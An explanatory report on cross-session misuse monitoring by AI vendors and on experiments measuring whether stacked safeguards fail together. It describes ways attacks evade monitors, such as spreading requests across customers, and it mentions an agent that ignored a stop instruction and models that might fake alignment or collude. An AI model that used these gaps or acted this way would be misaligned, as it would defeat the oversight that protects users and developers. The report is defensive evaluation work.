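Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026): someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. An administrator might ask either question, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

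Bayes' rule shows how weak signs add up:

odds of misuse = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × L_n

Each L is how many times likelier an attacker is to send a given request than an innocent user is. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and one account sends eight requests, each with an L of 5. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can use only one request, which puts the probability of misuse at 0.005%, far too low to justify a block. After all eight, the odds are 5⁸ / 100,000, or about 3.9 to 1, which is a probability of about 80%. These numbers are invented, and the real rise would be slower because related requests aren't independent evidence.

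A monitor also needs a record of an account's normal behaviour to detect stolen credentials. A thief using a company's API key may send requests that look ordinary individually, so the monitor has to detect a change in the account's behaviour. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the recent misuse Anthropic has seen involved stolen enterprise credentials.

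The two problems can occur together. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation that Anthropic had documented in September and that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Later review can also catch an agent that goes beyond its user's instructions, for example by continuing after the user has told it to stop.

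### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

Under zero data retention, the vendor doesn't keep prompts or answers after it has processed a request. Customers have to apply for this exception. OpenAI, for example, keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, but lets approved customers exclude their content. Classifiers that check single exchanges still work under zero retention because they need the text only while the model is handling it, but the vendor can't review several exchanges together because it hasn't kept the earlier ones.

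Anthropic had been considering a change to its data retention before Fable 5 came out. According to its safety roadmap, its leadership received an internal report on March 29, 2026, on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. In June, the month Fable 5 launched, Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer data from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days and promised not to train on it.

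Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report, quoted by Axios, it wrote that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". But it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

Regulated businesses generally accepted the security argument for storing their data but often couldn't allow the storage. A bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Other rules limit who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so an Anthropic employee who opened a flagged conversation could see text that only the customer's cleared staff may read.

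Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that the period had to be 30 days. If the attacker in the example above sent one request every ten days, a 30-day window would hold about three of them, and the probability of misuse would reach only about 0.1%. A longer window would catch slower attackers but put more data at risk.

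### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the stored data to the customer. Suppose someone steals a bank's API key and spends a week using Claude to look for ways into another company's network.

1. **Storage.** The system transfers each prompt and answer to the bank's own cloud account and promptly deletes the temporary copies. The bank controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log.

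2. **Analysis.** Automated software examines a rolling window of this traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that the software runs "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data.

3. **Alert.** If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists the contents, which include the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations. The case doesn't contain the conversations themselves.

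4. **Review.** The bank's security staff look up those conversations, decide whether the activity was legitimate and report back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert, but its employees can't open the conversations.

When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and all the data stays in the provider's environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that he expects this cost to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage.

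Anthropic says EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". That is true in that nobody at Anthropic reads the text or keeps a copy. But unlike zero retention, which leaves no record, EFS requires the customer to keep 30 days of prompts and answers, which a thief could steal or a court could order the customer to produce. The customer also has to trust that the monitoring software, which reads the text, releases only what Anthropic says it does.

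### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. Its design has much in common with that of EFS, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) shows. Bloomberg had already reported in August that Anthropic was developing such a system, so EFS wasn't simply a reply to OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic (EFS) | OpenAI (Private Safety Processing) |
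|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | Customer's cloud account | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in encrypted form |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | Customer's staff | Customer's staff |
| What the vendor receives | An alert, monitoring metadata and the customer's report | The category and severity of the alert |
| What follows an alert | The customer investigates and decides how to respond | OpenAI may act against the account, and the customer can appeal |

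A customer that appeals to OpenAI can choose to share the relevant text. If it doesn't, OpenAI has to decide from the category and severity alone.

OpenAI's promise has exceptions that bring back some of the older monitoring. After written notice, it can withdraw zero retention from a customer for a particular model. The customer's content then stays in encrypted logs on OpenAI's systems, which staff may read only if the law requires it. OpenAI can also let staff read content that its classifiers have flagged if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It also keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even under zero retention.

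These exceptions make the system less private but more useful against customers suspected of misuse. They also mean that a business can't assume zero retention will apply to every future model.

In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). With EFS, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

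### What customers gain and what the vendor can no longer see

The added privacy allows some businesses to use models they would otherwise have had to avoid. The security chief of Wells Fargo, one of the banks consulted, said that EFS gave the bank what it had asked for, with logs in its own environment under its own keys. An analyst at Gartner, quoted by CBINEWS, thought that such designs could make AI easier to adopt in finance and health care, depending on how vendors implement them.

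Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators classify as globally systemically important. Help Net Security describes this as feedback from a self-selected group of large buyers. The feedback shows that these buyers wanted the design, but not how many other businesses will adopt it or have the staff to run it.

Customers now have to handle the alerts themselves, so staffing matters. Anthropic acknowledges that a human reviewer helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Because misuse is rare, most alerts may be false, and a small security team could spend much of its time reviewing harmless conversations. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

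The customer can review some threats better than Anthropic can. A bank can quickly find out whether one of its engineers sent a strange request or was running an authorised security test, and it wants to stop a thief or a runaway agent as much as Anthropic does. The arrangement works less well when the threat comes from the customer. If criminals set up a company to get access, or if a dishonest employee handles the alerts, the Safety Case goes to the people it is about. Anthropic would still receive its own alert, but without the text it would struggle to tell an attack from legitimate security work. Checking which organisations are eligible reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

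Misuse spread across customers is also harder to detect, because Anthropic's staff can't compare conversations held by different customers. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example has stolen keys from two companies and sends four requests through each. Based on either company's record alone, the estimated probability of misuse would be no higher than about 0.6%, compared with 80% for all eight requests together. Anthropic could compare the metadata of alerts from different customers, but these requests might not trigger any alerts.

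Anthropic also learns less from each attack, because it can't use data from EFS to train its models or classifiers. The fast retraining it planned for Claude Opus 4's classifiers depends on examples of new attacks, and for EFS customers it has to rely on what their security teams report.

### Which claims have evidence behind them

There is fairly good evidence that harmful work can be spread over many sessions, because Anthropic has documented real cases. There is much less evidence about how well the new monitoring detects it. Neither company's announcement includes a detection rate, a false positive rate or a comparison of different storage periods, so Anthropic's description of EFS as "state-of-the-art" is an untested claim.

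A vendor could test this without reading any customer's data. It could replay known attacks among ordinary synthetic traffic, split them over different numbers of days and accounts, and publish the share detected with windows of 1, 7 and 30 days. It could also measure how much detection falls when an attack is divided between customers.

Gogia considers the design entirely feasible, because security teams have long worked with signals derived from data they don't keep, but he thinks its privacy claims are difficult to verify. He adds that zero retention moves forensic work to the customer instead of removing it, and that OpenAI's system isn't a forensic record. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that the technical details weren't public at the time of the preview. OpenAI's documentation has since referred customers to a technical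 white paper.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that hardware methods such as confidential computing can give stronger guarantees than a written policy while still supporting safety checks. In confidential computing, a processor runs software in an isolated area that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. Remote attestation lets the customer check which software is running there. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work in this area, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are difficult because a new version of the monitoring software could behave differently from the one the customer checked.

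When Anthropic announced EFS, it gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. For these customers, it went without the kind of monitoring it had called essential a few weeks earlier, which raises a question about how necessary that monitoring is. A temporary gap for known businesses may be a reasonable risk, since the classifiers still check each exchange. But the decision suggests that Anthropic gave considerable weight to keeping customers.

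### What was available by December 2026

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23, after private tests with Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe. It works with Anthropic's own platform and the AWS version of that platform, as well as with Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Customers can store their data with Amazon or Google. Support for Microsoft Foundry, announced in September, was not yet available.

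Non-enterprise customers didn't get the same choice. Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reported in September that the 30-day rule still applied to those using the most capable models, whose data Anthropic itself keeps.

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). It is meant for eligible business and API customers and doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans. To combine it with zero retention, customers have to set up their own storage.

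On November 25, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an early test of Private Inference with a small group of customers. Private Inference uses confidential computing to hide prompts and answers from OpenAI, even while the model is processing them. OpenAI had set no date for a wider release.

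## Experiments on whether stacked safeguards fail together

The argument for defense in depth is that the failure rates of independent layers multiply. If two independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten independent layers that each fail 10% of the time, which would all fail together only once in ten billion cases. But if the ten layers always fail on the same cases, the stack still fails 10% of the time, the same as a single layer.

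Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. For example, LlamaFirewall's two checks miss some of the same attacks, while Anthropic's probe and external classifier complement each other well. Two 2026 studies measured this overlap directly, one on a chatbot with seven layers and the other on checks of an agent's actions.

### How correlation changes the joint miss rate

The φ (phi) correlation measures how far two layers miss the same attacks. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. Suppose testers send 1,000 attacks to two layers:

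| | Second layer misses | Second layer catches |
|---|---|---|
| First layer misses | 55 | 45 |
| First layer catches | 45 | 855 |

To get φ, multiply the two cells where the layers agree, subtract the product of the two where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

φ = (55 × 855 − 45 × 45) / √(100 × 900 × 100 × 900) = 0.5

If the layers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of attacks that both miss is

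joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both rates equal p, this becomes p² + φp(1 − p). In the example, it gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, compared with 1% for independent layers. The second layer still catches 45 of the 100 attacks the first one misses, but an independent layer would catch 90.

φ is harder to interpret when one layer is much stronger than the other. If the layers miss 1% and 10% of attacks, φ can't exceed 0.30, even if every attack that gets past the stronger layer also gets past the weaker one. A φ of 0.30 can therefore mean complete overlap.

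Layers also wrongly block harmless requests. If any layer can block a request by itself, adding another can raise the number of wrong blocks but never lower it. Seven independent layers that each block 1% of harmless requests would together block 6.8% (1 − 0.99⁷). The total is lower if the layers tend to block the same harmless requests, because a request blocked by two layers is still only one wrong block. A system that blocks only when two classifiers agree, as OpenAI's biology monitor does, wrongly blocks fewer requests but misses more harmful ones.

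### Seven layers around one chatbot

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven layers of safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, openly available model with weak safety training. They chose a weak model because testing whether layers fail together requires layers that sometimes fail. An automated attacker that knew the defense targeted each layer with each of 100 forbidden requests, repeatedly revising its prompt to get past the layer and draw a harmful answer. They ran each search three times. They set the thresholds of the two text filters and the two probes so that each blocked about 1% of ordinary instructions.

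| Layer | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the model's own training | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual surface statistics | 74% | 8% |
| Early probe | Reads activations near the start of the network | 75% | 15% |
| Middle probe | Reads activations halfway through | 73% | 26% |
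| Refusal-priming prompt | Encourages refusals through the system prompt | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs slightly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies the prompt and the answer | 3% | 26% |
| All except the guard model | | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | | 2% | 83% |

The harmless requests in the table are counterparts to the forbidden ones, so they are harder to classify than ordinary traffic. That is why the middle probe led to refusals of 26% of them, even though its threshold was meant to block only 1% of ordinary instructions.

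The guard model provided nearly all the protection, but its strength depended on the attack. A second kind of automated attacker got past it 19% of the time, despite trying only about a thirtieth as many prompts as the first. Testing against the first attacker alone would have made the guard model look much stronger than it was.

### What difficult requests do to the correlation

The first version of the study, from August 2026, found a positive φ, from 0.30 to 0.75, in all fifteen pairs of layers it could measure, meaning that both layers failed on the same requests more often than they would if their failures were independent. The guard model let through too few attacks to calculate a meaningful correlation for its pairs. For example, the likelihood filter failed on 66% of requests and the middle probe on 68%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 45% of requests,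 but both failed on 58%.

This doesn't show that the layers have the same weakness. Suppose half of the forbidden requests are easy to get answered, and an attacker beats any given layer on 90% of them. The other half are hard, and the attacker beats any given layer on only 10%. Within each half, two layers fail independently. Each layer then fails on half of all requests, and both fail on

(0.9² + 0.1²) / 2 = 41%

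The product of their overall miss rates is only 25%, and their correlation (φ) is 0.64. The correlation comes entirely from mixing easy and hard requests, and it disappears within each half.

The August version tested for this by comparing requests of similar difficulty, measured by how many of the other layers the attacker had beaten on them. After correction for the number of tests, only the two probes were still significantly associated. This result was unstable. When the team graded every answer five times and used the majority verdict, three pairs were associated. When it set the thresholds on different data, only the likelihood filter and the early probe were. Each difficulty group contained only about 15 requests, so the test could easily have missed real associations in the other pairs.

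Another problem with the August version was that its searches shared random numbers. If two layers did nothing to hinder the search, the attacker could repeat the same steps against both, making the layers look more alike than they were. The revised version gives each search its own random numbers and adds a control in which the attacker faces the unguarded model three times.

The results of these three runs correlated with each other at an average φ of 0.62. These runs had no layers, so the correlation had to come from the requests, the attacker and the grading. The fifteen pairs of layers now had φ values from 0.49 to 0.65, and none could be distinguished from 0.62. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unguarded model reduced the average φ from 0.585 to 0.171.

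The study can't show what causes the remaining association. The layers may share a weakness because they all surround the same model. The association could also come from how the test requests were written, or from the automated grader, which gave a different verdict 4.7% of the time when run twice on the same answer. To find out, researchers would need to keep the same layers and change the model. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on a Llama 2 model with stronger safety training, but attacks succeeded against the unguarded model on only about 15% of requests, too few to measure the correlations reliably.

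Multiplying the layers' miss rates underestimates how often they all fail, whatever causes them to fail together. The cause matters more when a developer chooses the next layer. If two layers share a weakness, replacing one with a different type should help, but if some requests are just easier to get answered, a different type may fail on them too.

### Predicting the stack from its parts

The correlations above come from attacking each layer separately with different prompts, but in a product every layer would receive the same ones. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 attack prompts to every layer, the likelihood filter and the early probe had a φ of 1, but only because neither blocked any of the prompts.

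A high block rate can be just as misleading. In the Llama 2 experiment, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway. A tester can easily spot both problems by also sending the prompts to the model without safeguards.

To predict how often an attack would beat the six layers together, without the guard model, the team counted the requests on which the attacker had beaten all six separately. The prediction was 47%, but a direct attack on the assembled stack succeeded on 57% of requests. The stack still held up better than the strongest single layer, which the attacker beat on 65%. The team attributes the gap between the predicted and actual rates to interactions between the layers.

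Chance may explain much of it, however. The attacker doesn't succeed on the same requests every time. Given its 74% success rate against the unguarded model and the φ of 0.62 between runs, it would succeed in both of two runs on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%

of requests. The same counting method would therefore predict 67% for a stack of two layers that do nothing, when the true figure is 74%. That 7-point gap is about the size of the gaps of 7 to 9 points that the team found for four real pairs of layers.

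In the August version, the error was in the opposite direction. The counting method predicted a 19% success rate against the six layers, but the direct attack never succeeded. The revised version starts the attacker from prompts that already work on the unguarded model and loosens the threshold of the token-anomaly filter, which was the strongest layer in August. These changes probably explain much of the reversal, so a success rate of zero may only mean that the attacker didn't search well enough.

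The evidence that layers interact is much stronger for harmless requests, because no attacker is searching for prompts and the refusals were the same in all three runs. When the team tested the layers one at a time, 60 of the 100 requests were refused by at least one layer. The full stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no layer had refused by itself. The refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator both change how the model answers, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The stack also refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless requests chosen to reveal excessive refusals.

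These rates come from small, old models and single-message attacks, so they aren't estimates for current products. Anthropic's and OpenAI's production stacks refuse far fewer harmless requests. But the experiment shows that a developer can't calculate a stack's refusal rate from the rates of its individual layers.

### Rules and models that check an agent's actions

Of the layers around Vicuna, only the token-anomaly filter works without a language model. It had almost no effect, so the study couldn't establish whether a simple rule complements a model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this for checks that decide whether an agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database.

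One layer has 174 rules that each check the text of the action for a pattern. The other four are language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Every layer outputs allow, warn, block or review, and review passes the decision to a person.

The 1,119 test actions come from three collections. The developers had tuned the rules on the 300 actions in the first collection and had patched them after some of the 630 actions in the second revealed gaps. The rules weren't designed for the 189 actions in the third, which mostly involve cloud services and software infrastructure. Across all three collections, 560 actions should have been blocked.

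The rules missed 13.4% of these actions and the Opus judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions, close to the measured 1.3%. The Haiku judge also missed 10.5%. If its misses were independent of the Opus judge's, both judges would miss 1.1%, or about 6 actions, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

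n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third as much as an independent layer would. In the table, a review verdict counts as a miss.

| Pair | φ, median and range | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with one judge | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) | 1.86–2.09 |
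| Two judges | 0.43 (0.33 to 0.60) | 1.22–1.44 |

This is good evidence that, on these actions, rules and models fail together less often than two models do, probably because the rules match exact text while the judges interpret it. Pairing models from different companies helped much less. Pairs that included a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, were worth only 1.26 to 1.34 layers on the two collections where it was tested.

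The evidence doesn't establish that rules and judges are independent. Yang ran an equivalence test to check whether any remaining association was small enough to ignore, and no pair passed after correction for multiple tests. For one pair, the odds ratio could plausibly be from 0.3 to 10, where 1 means no association. The reason the judges fail together is also unclear. Difficult cases explained between 32% and 62% of their excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted reviews.

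Yang notes that the judges' correlations are similar to the 0.30–0.75 found in the August study. This similarity now means less, because the revised version of that study found about as much correlation with no layers present.

### What a layer adds to an existing stack

A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang took the dangerous actions that all three missed and counted how many another layer would catch. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing new, because the judges already caught those actions. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself but still caught 9 that the judges missed.

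Even when the correlation between layers' failures is low, a layer's usefulness depends on its miss rate. In the third collection, the rules missed 53% of the actions that should have been blocked, compared with about 6% in the other two. A layer with a 53% miss rate lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two fail independently.

The results also depend on how a study counts requests for review. The GPT-5.5 judge flagged 47 of the 560 actions for review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed, and this choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. A developer should count a review as a catch only if someone is available to carry it out.

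The results also depend on the judge's version. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms on 379 harmless ones. When Yang repeated the test with Sonnet 4.6, misses fell to 21 but false alarms rose to 76, so counting only misses would have made the older version look better.

The study included no attackers who adapted to the checks. Someone who knows the rules can write a dangerous action that none of them matches, so the low correlation between rules and judges might not hold under a deliberate attack. Yang warns developers not to treat an n near 2 as protection against such an attack.

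### Whether training methods share failure conditions

Both experiments tested safeguards that developers can switch on and off. Dung and Mai considered methods for training or modifying a model to behave safely, and were mainly concerned with catastrophe caused by very capable AI. They compared seven methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail.

Their strongest case involves three methods that fit easily into current training. The first rewards answers that people rate highly. The second uses another AI's ratings, based on written principles. The third, weak-to-strong generalization, has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model. According to the analysis, all three could fail in the same five conditions:

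- The model's abilities become extreme or improve in a sudden jump.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- Training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but differently in new situations.

The second and third methods share a sixth condition, collusion between AI systems. The analysis didn't cover OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which is closest to the second method because another model scores the answers. If Dung and Mai are right, another round of training with AI feedback would give a developer little protection against these conditions.

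Other methods share fewer causes of failure. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the activations linked to a concept such as honesty. In the paper's table, the only condition that could make both fail is bad behaviour in new situations. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose model.

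The analysis is useful for generating hypotheses, but it contains no measurements. Dung and Mai call it exploratory and uncertain, and some entries in their table are debatable. For instance, in iterated amplification, a person splits a task among weaker AIs, and the model then learns from the combined result. Dung and Mai mark this technique as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

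Knowing that the same condition can defeat two methods also isn't enough to determine how often they fail together. Suppose each method fails 10% of the time. If a condition that defeats both occurs 2% of the time and their other failures are independent, both fail in about 2.7% of cases. If that condition occurs 8% of the time, both fail in about 8% of cases, but the table would look the same.

The analysis leaves out monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. Dung and Mai consider these promising because they work so differently from the ones analyzed, but that assumption needs testing.

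### How to test a stack

These results suggest a test in five steps.

1. **Test the model without safeguards.** Run the attacks and the harmless requests on the guarded model alone, and repeat the attacks. This shows how much of the apparent protection comes from the model and how much the results vary by chance.

2. **Attack the complete stack.** Use several kinds of attacker that can adapt to the whole system. Start them with prompts that already work on the unguarded model, so that a low success rate is less likely to result from a poor search.

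3. **Remove one layer at a time.** Repeat the attacks on each reduced stack, and let the attackers adapt again. The increase in successful attacks is the protection that the missing layer was adding. If two layers catch the same attacks, removing either one may change nothing, so test the stack without both before dropping them.

4. **Count the harmless requests lost.** Include ordinary traffic as well as legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. Count every request that doesn't get an answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model refused.

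5. **Repeat the test after changes.** Record which model version actually ran. In Yang's study, the service used a different version of Opus from the intended one in 50 of 112 batches. For 36 of those, the only trace was the record of which version had answered each call.

The third and fourth steps lead to a rule for keeping a layer. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, H the harm from a missed one, and F the harm from a wrong block. If removing the layer raises the miss rate by ΔM and lowers wrong refusals by ΔB, the layer is worth keeping when

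π × ΔM × H > (1 − π) × ΔB × F

Removing the guard model from the seven safeguard layers around Vicuna raised attack success from 2.3% to 57.3% and lowered refusals of harmless requests only from 83% to 82%. The guard model refused 26% of harmless requests when used alone, but the other six layers already refused nearly all of the same ones. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and these rates apply to all traffic, adding the guard model to the other layers is worthwhile when missing a harmful request is at least 1,800 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

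Adding the other six to the guard model is much harder to justify. It lowered attack success from 3.0% to 2.3% but raised refusals from 26% to 83%, so a missed harmful request would have to be about 8 million times as bad as a blocked harmless one for the trade to be worthwhile. Even the small gain in protection is uncertain, because the team would need about 8,000 independent attempts on each version to reliably detect a difference between 3.0% and 2.3%, and it had 300.
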